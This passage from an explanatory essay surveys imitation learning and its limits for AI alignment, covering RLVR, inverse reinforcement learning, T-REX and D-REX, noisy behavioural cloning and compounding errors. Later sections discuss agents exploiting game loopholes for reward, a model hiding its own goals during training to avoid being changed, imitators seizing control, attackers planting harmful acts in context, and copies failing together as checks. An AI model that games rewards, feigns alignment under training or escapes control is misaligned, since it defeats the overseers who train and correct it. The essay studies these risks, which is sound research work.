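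Yue and colleagues had already checked the base model's reasoning by hand on 25 school-level problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Lucky guesses may exaggerate the base models' advantage in mathematics, but they probably don't account for all of it.

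Another reply is that the total number of solvable problems hides gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others as training continued. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO similarly lost 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve and gained 5.4%.

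Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem is out of reach. A model with a 0.1% success rate has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 with no further training. The overtraining paper has stronger evidence from a run that trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts. This run raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests, and chance successes on a few problems could not easily explain that increase.

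How developers train a model affects whether the range of problems it can solve shrinks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that a simple reward for correct answers mainly makes common correct solutions more reliable, while training should also preserve rare ones and discover new ones. The paper tested a method that protects rare solutions, and most of the benefit came from keeping the ability to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve. The experiments covered only one family of models and two mathematics tests.

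*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that RLVR changed the models' output without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors. This is the most recent evidence, and it favours the view that RLVR mostly redistributes probability. It doesn't rule out new abilities on longer tasks, where a solution may combine many steps the model can already perform.

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the solution about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 would be practically zero. If training on shorter problems raised the success rate to 95% per step, the model would solve the 20-step problem 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it would not have produced the whole solution in any realistic number of attempts.

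## Recovering the aim behind poor demonstrations

Lowering the temperature cannot make a robot do something that the person it copies never managed. To do that, the robot has to infer what the person was trying to do, as infants seem to when an adult fails to finish an action. The main approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the person's behaviour. A program can then search for the best way to earn that reward, which may not be the way the person chose.

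### Reading values from frequencies

Many methods assume that the demonstrator is noisily rational, which means that they pick better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. The usual formula for the probability of action a is

P(a) = exp(k V(a)) / Σ exp(k V(b))

where V(a) is the action's value to the demonstrator, the sum runs over all the available actions b, and k measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At k = 0 they choose at random, and as k grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. Reward models trained on human ratings use the same kind of formula.

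Suppose a courier takes the station road on 70% of days and the park road on the other 30%. Then

V(station) − V(park) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) / k = 0.85 / k.

We cannot determine k from the frequencies, so the difference in value could be 0.85 for a courier with k = 1 or 1.69 for a less reliable one with k = 0.5. But the station road is better for any positive k, so a program that maximizes value will take it every day.

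On this one choice, the program does no better than an imitator at a temperature near zero. Unlike the imitator, though, it can use the inferred values for other choices. Suppose the station road saves one minute, and the courier's other choices suggest that only time matters. If a new tunnel saves ten minutes, the program will use it, while an imitator has no example of anyone doing so.

The formula treats mistakes as random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that people also make systematic mistakes, which distort the inference. If 60% of couriers misread the same sign and take the wrong road, the formula values that road 0.41/k higher than the right one, and the program will take it every time.

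### Learning from ranked attempts

Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, so poor demonstrations produce a reward that favours poor behaviour. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. T-REX starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A network assigns a reward to every state, and each demonstration's total is the sum of its states' rewards. The network learns from pairs of demonstrations to give the higher-ranked one a higher total, as a reward model in RLHF learns from pairs of replies. Reinforcement learning then looks for behaviour with the highest total.

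Suppose a robot's three attempts at walking cover two, four and six metres, and are ranked in that order from worst to best. An imitator that copies all three will average about four metres. A reward that rises with distance explains the ranking, and a robot that maximizes it may learn to walk 20 metres. But a reward for moving the legs a lot might explain the ranking just as well, and the robot could earn that by kicking on the spot.

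Ranking demonstrations takes work, so Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) automated it in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Their method, D-REX, first clones the demonstrator. It then makes the clone act at random on a growing share of steps and ranks the noisier attempts lower. The table shows scores on Atari video games. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs. Each result is the average score from the best of three training runs, so it somewhat overstates typical performance.

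| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

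T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in six of seven games and on two simulated robots. When T-REX learned from novice human players, it beat the best of them in three of five games.

A high score does not prove that a method has recovered the demonstrator's aim. In Q*bert, T-REX's learned reward was a poor guide to the real score, but the agent trained on it happened to find a trick for repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge. D-REX exploited a known loophole in Q*bert that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, T-REX's learned reward function rewarded long games more than winning ones.

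Brown and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrators' average:

best possible total − demonstrators' average > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, d measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the best possible, and γ is the factor by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. If each step is worth at most one point and γ = 0.99, the best possible total is 100. With e = 0.01 and d = 0, the guarantee holds for demonstrators whose average total is below 98. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat, provided the learned reward is accurate.

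Ranking the demonstrations helps make the inferred reward more accurate. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour look optimal, but a single ranked pair rules that reward out. If each comparison halves the remaining reward functions, as random comparisons would on average, seven comparisons eliminate 99% of them.

D-REX gets its rankings by assuming that the demonstrator's habits are better than random behaviour. This can fail when demonstrators share a mistake. If they all take the same shortcut, adding noise makes the clone take it less often, so the learned reward may treat the shortcut as part of the aim. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises a different objection, that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complicated tasks. It instead estimates differences in skill within mixed data, without needing anyone to rank the demonstrations.

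Another way to beat the demonstrators is to reward exploration. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward for resembling the demonstrator with a bonus for reaching situations that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly. The paper reports better-than-expert results on Atari games and simulated robots, using fewer demonstrations than earlier work. It acknowledges that rewarding exploration may lead a learner to pursue a goal that the demonstrations do not imply.

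### Cloning the most common action

Lowering the temperature is less useful for robots, because their actions are often continuous, such as a steering angle. A common design outputs a bell curve over possible actions. Suppose 60% of drivers pass one metre to the left of a tree and 40% pass one metre to the right. The curve that best fits them is centred 20 centimetres left of the tree's centre, and lowering the temperature only makes the robot steer towards that point more consistently. Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022) call this behaviour mean-seeking in *ABC*, and found that a mode-seeking version of cloning did better on simple tasks and a simulated hopping robot.

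Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, look for the mode by training in rounds. After each round, they weight every recorded action by the probability the latest policy gives it, so unusual actions count for less in the next round. In the tree example, the curve's centre moves from 20 centimetres left of the middle in round one to 98 centimetres left in round five. For a choice between separate options, five perfect rounds would raise each probability to the fifth power, equivalent to sampling at T = 0.2.

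The experiments tested the method on simulated robots, using demonstrations from a skilled program that sometimes took a faulty action. The table shows scores from one test with 50,000 recorded steps, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the skilled program without the faults.

| Robot | One clone | Average of five clones | Five clones with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
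| Half-cheetah | 0.31 | 0.46 | 1.06 |
| Hopper | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The method used no rankings and no practice, but needed 25 times as much computation as a single clone. It did worse when the demonstrator's error was always to do nothing. Correct actions vary from moment to moment, while doing nothing always has the value zero, so it can form the highest peak even if the demonstrator usually acts correctly. The same thing happened with the person who often didn't know what day it was.

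Newer methods try to make use of poor data instead of just giving it less weight. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) describes a method that flags unusual states and actions, then trains a model on the rest to reconstruct what the flagged ones should have been. The method beat Sasaki and Yamashina's on robot arms, robot hands and walking robots. It always flags half the data, so if only 10% is faulty, at least four-fifths of what it flags is sound. The researchers also had to avoid discarding rare but essential actions, such as closing the gripper, which a statistical filter can easily mistake for errors.

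*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that produces movements by gradually removing noise. It uses poor demonstrations only at the noisiest and least noisy stages, and only good data in the middle stages. This worked for four types of poor data across six tasks. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025), the robot considers actions close to the one the person showed, since the person may have meant one of those. *SynIL* (2026) scores movements by how well their parts work together and uses the score as a reward.

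*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses retries to learn which parts of a demonstration were mistakes, and gives those parts less weight. Retries are useful evidence of intention because someone who reaches for a cup a second time probably did not mean to miss it the first time, even if such misses are common.

### How small slips lead to unfamiliar states

An imitator can perform worse than the people it learned from, because its own mistakes can lead it into situations that the demonstrations never covered. If the recorded drivers rarely drifted towards the kerb, for example, a robot trained on their data has hardly any examples of steering back.

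Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that an imitator that errs with probability ε in the situations its demonstrators reached may make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. If ε is 1% and the imitator never recovers from its first mistake, it makes about 37 mistakes over 100 steps and about 114 over 200. A demonstrator who errs just as often but recovers at once makes one mistake in 100 steps and two in 200.

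*Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher* (2026) describes robots trained on fluent expert demonstrations that could bring an object close to its target but failed in the last few centimetres. The experts almost never misaligned the object, so the data rarely showed how to correct its position. Slower demonstrations that spent more time on alignment improved the results. Developers who delete every imperfect demonstration may therefore delete the recoveries that a robot needs to learn.

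Drift can be much worse with continuous actions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially even if the demonstrator is consistent and the physical system settles on its own after a disturbance. An error that grows by 10% per step is 117 times as large after 50 steps and nearly 14,000 times as large after 100. When actions are discrete, such as tokens or chess moves, the growth is at most polynomial.

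The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. An action that stabilizes one destabilizes the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the demonstrator. In a simulation built to be this difficult, doing nothing eventually worked better than every learned policy.

The result covers imitators whose actions change smoothly with the situation and have either no random noise or a fixed amount of it. It also applies to inverse reinforcement learning if the learner gets no practice, so knowing the aim isn't enough to prevent drift. In the simulation, robots did better when they carried out four or eight actions before looking again, or when they used a diffusion policy, which can represent several distinct choices. More varied demonstrations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements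 in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies longer runs of actions and more varied data.

A more direct remedy is to ask the expert for help. In Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. If a mistake adds at most u to the loss before an expert could recover from it, the expected extra loss over T steps is about uTε, where ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches. With u = 2 and an error rate of 1%, the expected extra loss is about 2 over 100 steps.

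The benefit disappears if mistakes are irreversible, because u can then be as large as T. This is why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) could prove that asking the expert does not help in the worst case. DAgger also trains the learner to copy the expert's labels, so it reduces drift but does not correct the expert's mistakes.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the aim

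Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inverse reinforcement learning has a deeper problem than noisy data. They describe a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could explain that behaviour with many different pairs of p and R. For example, a courier who always takes the longer road might prefer that road, or might want to arrive sooner but be bad at choosing routes.

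| What the courier wants | How the courier acts on it |
|---|---|
| To arrive early | Sensibly, except for misreading one sign |
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habit |
| To avoid everything they do | By always choosing the worst option |
| To arrive late | By doing whatever would help them arrive early, except for misreading one sign |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour, so more observation cannot distinguish between them. For any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour. Whatever a robot does to help this courier, some reward that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

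When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Because any such pair generates the behaviour, its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The explanations in the three middle rows of the table need only a few lines more than that, so they are among the simplest available. The last row is the sensible explanation with a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, which adds almost nothing to its length.

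A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because a full account of someone's biases would have to contain many details. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about program length as a conjecture. The minus-sign argument does not depend on it and is enough to show that simplicity cannot distinguish an aim from its opposite. Both arguments require a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

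People's aims may still be knowable even if the argument is correct. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions.

### What else a learner can use

One response is to build in assumptions about how people make mistakes. Researchers have assumed noisy rationality, and have also modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. In the example of the sign that 60% of couriers misread, the program can correct for the sign if its effect is known. If the sign adds 1 to the log-odds of taking the wrong road, subtracting that amount gives an estimate that 64% would otherwise have taken the right one. But if the program subtracts less than 0.41, it will still infer that the couriers prefer the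 wrong road. Other researchers have tried to learn the errors from data, by starting with a noisily rational planner and adjusting it to fit someone who errs systematically.

People can also state their preferences. For T-REX, Brown and colleagues asked online workers which of two recorded games showed better play, and took the most common of six answers for each pair. The resulting rankings were right for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. Unlike the demonstrators' actions alone, rankings can reveal a mistake that the demonstrators share, as long as the people doing the ranking recognize it.

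Corrections offer similar evidence. If the courier says "I meant to turn left there", they probably took the long road by mistake. DAgger uses the expert's labels only as more behaviour to copy, but a learner could also treat a difference between a person's first action and their later correction as a sign that the first action was an error.

Statements and corrections are still behaviour, so the original argument also applies to them. A program has to assume that people usually say what they want and that a correction is closer to their aim than the action it replaces. These assumptions are more plausible than the assumption that people act perfectly, but they can fail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their values, and that people can change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Many of the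 students who guessed marbles still preferred matching on reflection.

A program might also look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe her hand is better, or she may want Bob to win and believe his hand is better because he seems confident. She would call in either case, but an observer who could read her reasoning would see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would still have to know what each part of that reasoning represented, which is much harder to establish in a human brain than in a program with labelled variables.

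## What this means for aligning AI by imitation

Inferring someone's aim from their behaviour requires assumptions that the behaviour can't supply. Plain imitation avoids this inference, which is part of its appeal as a safety strategy. If a system acts the way a trusted person would, it should be about as safe and as capable as that person. Christiano, in *Against mimicry*, calls such a system a copycat. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so a user who would never plot to take over the world gets a system that won't either. Both its safety and its capability depend on what the system does with the person's mistakes.

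### Proposals for imitating trusted people

Christiano suggests collecting demonstrations by remote control, so that the user's outputs take the same form as the machine's. When the machine does things that people cannot do by hand, a simpler AI system can help the user, for example by handling basic movements, and the imitator learns from their joint demonstrations.

Repeating this step gives a proposal called iterated amplification. Developers train a model to imitate one person. That person then takes on harder tasks by giving parts of them to copies of the model, and a new model learns to imitate the whole team's output. Christiano and Amodei present amplification as a way to train systems on tasks that people cannot directly perform or judge. If the person has two copies to help in each round, and the first copies can do nothing, the model after n rounds imitates the combined work of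 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 after ten rounds.

Small error rates add up in a team of 1,023 imitated people. If each person gets their part wrong 1% of the time and nobody notices, the whole task comes out right about once in 29,000 attempts. Giving each part to three copies and taking the majority answer raises the success rate to 74%, if the copies make mistakes independently.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose using a language model to predict what people would write, and describing to it circumstances in which people would write something useful. When they prompted a version of GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it produced text stating that no single solution exists. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it produced text claiming a full solution.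 They point out that a text claiming to solve the problem may not be the model's best attempt at solving it.

Developers who align AI by imitation want the model to predict people and not other AI systems, whose output may be unsafe. This gets harder as users ask for more impressive work, because that work is more likely to come from an AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by people in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. Suppose AI systems write 1% of all documents, and that one in 1,000 AI documents contains a major discovery, compared with one in a million human documents. A document containing a major discovery would then have a 91% chance of being written by AI, so a model asked for one would usually imitate an AI system.

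*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks the demonstrator to act when it is unsure. It keeps a list of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks with the remaining probability. If one model predicts that the demonstrator brakes 90% of the time and swerves 10%, and another predicts 70% and 30%, the imitator brakes 70% of the time, swerves 10% and asks 20%.

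They tested this in a simulated travel agency whose three clients quit if their restaurant recommendations no longer seem to suit them. The imitator started with about half a million possible models and asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. No client quit in 20 runs. A client wanted a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of those steps.

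Cohen and colleagues also prove a bound on how likely the imitator is to cause an event that the demonstrator would have been unlikely to cause. The bound is far too loose to use as it stands. With the travel agency's numbers, and with all the models equally likely at the start, it exceeds 100% unless the event's probability under the demonstrator has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. The proof also assumes that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly.

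The design ensures that, while the true model stays on the list, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would in the same situation. But it may still choose a harmful action as often as the demonstrator would.

### How capable an imitator can be

Suppose there are 100 problems whose answers a program can check. On each of 60, 70% of demonstrators find the right answer. On each of another 30, only 30% do, and the rest all make the same mistake. On each of five more, some demonstrators know one half of the solution and others know the other half. No demonstrator knows any part of the solution to the last five. The table shows the most problems that different systems could solve.

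| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Samples from the learned frequencies | 51 on average |
| Gives the most common answer | 60 |
| Also combines what different demonstrators know | 65 |
| Also learns from a reward for correct answers | 95 |

Choosing the most common answer instead of sampling solves 18 more problems where demonstrators' errors are scattered, but nine fewer where they share the same error. Combining the demonstrators' knowledge adds at most five problems and is unreliable in practice. The model that Abreu and colleagues trained answered only a third of the two-step questions that needed two experts. Training with a reward adds the 30 problems that only a minority of demonstrators got right, but this works only because a program can check the answers. Researchers still disagree about whether reward training can solve problems like the last five.

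### Predicting people and being one

These totals depend on the assumption that a perfect imitator needs no more than human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, disputes this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He imagines a web page that lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, as in 8,633, 89, 97. The author could choose the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factorise the product to predict what comes next. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper depends on what happened in the experiment, and the model has to predict a passage one token at a time even if its author took hours to write it.

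Such cases are consistent with the rule that a model which matches its demonstrators does no better than their average. Whoever wrote the list is right every time because they knew the factors before writing the product. A model that matched this record would factorise better than a person who saw only the product.

Yudkowsky also argues that an actress who knows you well enough to play you, errors included, need not be as error-prone as you are. By the same reasoning, a model might be able to work out the right answer and still give a wrong one because it predicts the author would make a mistake. Codex, which wrote buggier code after buggy prompts, may have been doing something like this.

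Several commenters agreed that the training task keeps rewarding improvement past human level, but rejected Yudkowsky's claim that it is "harder than being an actual human". They argued that being human has no maximum score either, since a person can always get better at chess. They also objected that a task's difficulty doesn't determine how well a particular network will do it. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models won't factorise large numbers through this training.

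Another objection is that the training task doesn't determine what kind of system it produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models with people, who at one level also predict what their senses will register next. On that view, "predictor" describes how both learn but doesn't specify what they can do.

Yudkowsky's argument should raise a developer's estimate of how much an imitation-trained model can work out more than their estimate of what it will write. Hubinger and colleagues note that if nobody today could plausibly do a task at a superhuman level, a model that predicts today's text won't do it at that level either, even if it has the ability. To use that ability, the developer has to either give the model a description of circumstances in which such text would exist, which risks making it predict an AI author, or train it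 differently.

### Systems that have passed their demonstrators

By late 2026, systems trained beyond imitation had solved problems that no person had solved. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the prediction loss of OpenAI's models before any later tuning. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began resolving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Nobody had written down solutions to the open problems, so the models could not have copied them.

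Better prediction is probably part of the reason. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most other methods use intelligence that comes from training a predictor. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

But a model's prediction loss doesn't measure what it learns after pretraining. The Rupture Brief cites figures from Anthropic in which GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Because the two losses are so close, the difference in scores must come mostly from what happened after pretraining.

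### A rare harmful act at a billion decisions a day

Imitation's promise of safety is weaker for harmful acts that trusted people commit very rarely. If careful office workers delete a customer's only copy of some records once in every 100,000 decisions, someone who makes 200 decisions a day would do this about once in 500 working days, and few employers would call them dangerous. An imitator that copies this rate exactly and makes a billion decisions a day would do so 10,000 times a day.

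Five million such workers would do the same amount of damage. If the imitator merely replaced them, customers would be no worse off on average. But a cheap system also makes decisions that nobody would have paid a person to make, and it can make many of them before anyone notices a problem. Attackers can also exploit the error rate by repeating a request. If each attempt has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of producing the harmful act, an attacker who makes 100,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting it at least once.

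Whether a lower temperature helps depends on where the harmful acts occur. In each row of the table, demonstrators commit one harmful act per 100,000 decisions, and every decision is between one harmful and one harmless option. The last three columns show the number of harmful acts per day.

| Where demonstrators commit the harmful act | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally rarely in every situation | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 |
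| 40% of the time in one situation in 40,000 | 10,000 | 7,692 | 0 |
| 60% of the time in one situation in 60,000 | 10,000 | 11,538 | 16,667 |

If the harmful acts are random slips, halving the temperature cuts them from 10,000 a day to one every ten days. If they come from a misunderstanding that most people share in one unusual situation, the harmful act is the most common choice in that situation, and a temperature near zero makes it almost certain. A developer who knew only the overall rate could not tell which case applied. Testing on a few thousand typical decisions wouldn't help much, because the unusual situation would probably never come up.

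The record of earlier actions can also create a dangerous situation. Suppose one demonstrator in 1,000 is malicious and acts harmfully in 1% of decisions, while the others never do. The average is again one in 100,000. Once a harmful act appears in the record, though, a good imitator continues as a malicious demonstrator would, and its rate of harmful acts rises a thousandfold to 1%. An attacker could plant such an act in the record. A low temperature would still prevent another harmful act, since even malicious demonstrators usually act harmlessly, but it would guarantee one if they acted harmfully more often than not.

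### Copies that fail together

If a million people independently face the same decision and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, about 10,000 will fail, and the number will nearly always be within 300 of that. A million copies of one model, given the same information at a temperature near zero, will all make the same choice. If that choice is wrong on one day in 100, the copies still average 10,000 failures a day, but all million failures happen on the same day. Banks and hospitals can keep enough spare staff to handle a steady 1% of failures, but not a day when every copy fails.

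Copies of a model are also poor at checking each other. If two people must approve each payment, and each independently approves 1% of fraudulent payments by mistake, one fraudulent payment in 10,000 gets through. If two copies wrongly approve the same 1%, one in 100 gets through. Raising the sampling temperature makes their choices vary only if the model gives some probability to rejecting the payment. A person or a differently trained model is a better second check, provided they haven't learned the same mistake.

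### When the copy is not exact

The calculations so far assume that the system can match the person it imitates. Christiano's main objection to copycats is that most of them can't, and that the best imitation available may then be terrible. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them.

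The person fails 5% of the time and never stacks blocks slowly. If the robot can only stack slowly or fail, then by many measures it imitates the person best by failing every time. It then matches the person 5% of the time, whereas it would never match them if it always stacked slowly. The reverse KL between robot and person is log 20, or about 3, if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever succeeds slowly. The robot therefore always makes an error that was rare for the person and was not their most likely behavior, without any change in temperature.

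The user wants the robot to succeed, even if slowly. Christiano's fallback is to have the robot maximise either an aim inferred from the person's behaviour or a rater's score for how well it reproduces what the person intended. Both options bring back the problem of finding out what the person intended.

### Whether an imitator could seize control

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation against a more extreme worry, that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would let everyone die if they had such control. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, making it a very bad imitator.

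Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary. One, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, is that a system able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, which would find that controlling people is the best way to achieve its goals. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* similarly suggests that a competent imitator of human decisions would recover an approximate planning process. Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning is a bit lazy, and that an imitator needs only this kind of planning. They add that a plan the model forms in order to predict someone has no effect on the world unless something carries it out.

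Another argument is that a model might develop goals of its own, imitate people during training to avoid being changed, and act on those goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that a goal-seeking part of the network would have nothing to do during training except approve the output of the part that imitates people. A constant could do that just as well, so training should tend to replace the goal-seeking part with something more useful. They acknowledge that this isn't conclusive.

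Even a perfect imitation of a person may be unsafe in situations where people themselves are unsafe. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worries about how people, and therefore their imitators, would behave in extreme or unusual circumstances. For example, nobody has held absolute power over humanity, so there is no record of what a person would do with it. Cohen and Hutter's argument is stronger for a system with ordinary powers, but it concerns extinction, so it does not apply to the 10,000 deleted records a day.

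### Staying with imitation, or adding rewards

A developer could accept the limit that imitation puts on a model's ability. Thousands of fast copies of a competent researcher would be valuable even if none of them were cleverer than the original, and other researchers could check their work. Hubinger and colleagues consider careful conditioning of predictive models the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from language models.

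Imitation can also restrain other training. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes driving systems that practised for 20 billion steps, with a penalty for departing from a model cloned from human drivers. The penalty was the forward KL, which is a weak guard against new behaviour. A system that copied the cloned model 90% of the time, and otherwise did things the model never does, would have a forward KL of only 0.11.

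Reverse KL, the usual choice for language models, would be infinite in that case, but a learned imitator seldom gives any action a probability of exactly zero. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, show that an imitator can leave some probability on acts that its demonstrators would never commit, and that reward training can exploit this. At the penalty strength that Kirk and colleagues used, β = 0.05, training can raise an act's probability from one in 100,000 to one half if its reward is just 0.58 points higher than that of the alternatives. A model can therefore stay close to an imitator in this sense and still do something terrible half the time.

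They propose tying the system to the imitator that asks for help, which would give such acts little or no probability. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models. The researchers also concede that a tie strong enough to rule out radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system can do.

That loss of ability is the main reason to doubt that developers will stop at imitation. A developer that did would have given up roughly the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time leading companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these methods caused the speedup, but it gives competitors little reason to stop at imitation.

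Restricting imitation alone could make matters worse. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on prediction loss, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that prediction loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that companies held to such a limit would scale up reinforcement learning instead, which may be more dangerous. They could stay within the limit while moving their models further from anything a person would do.
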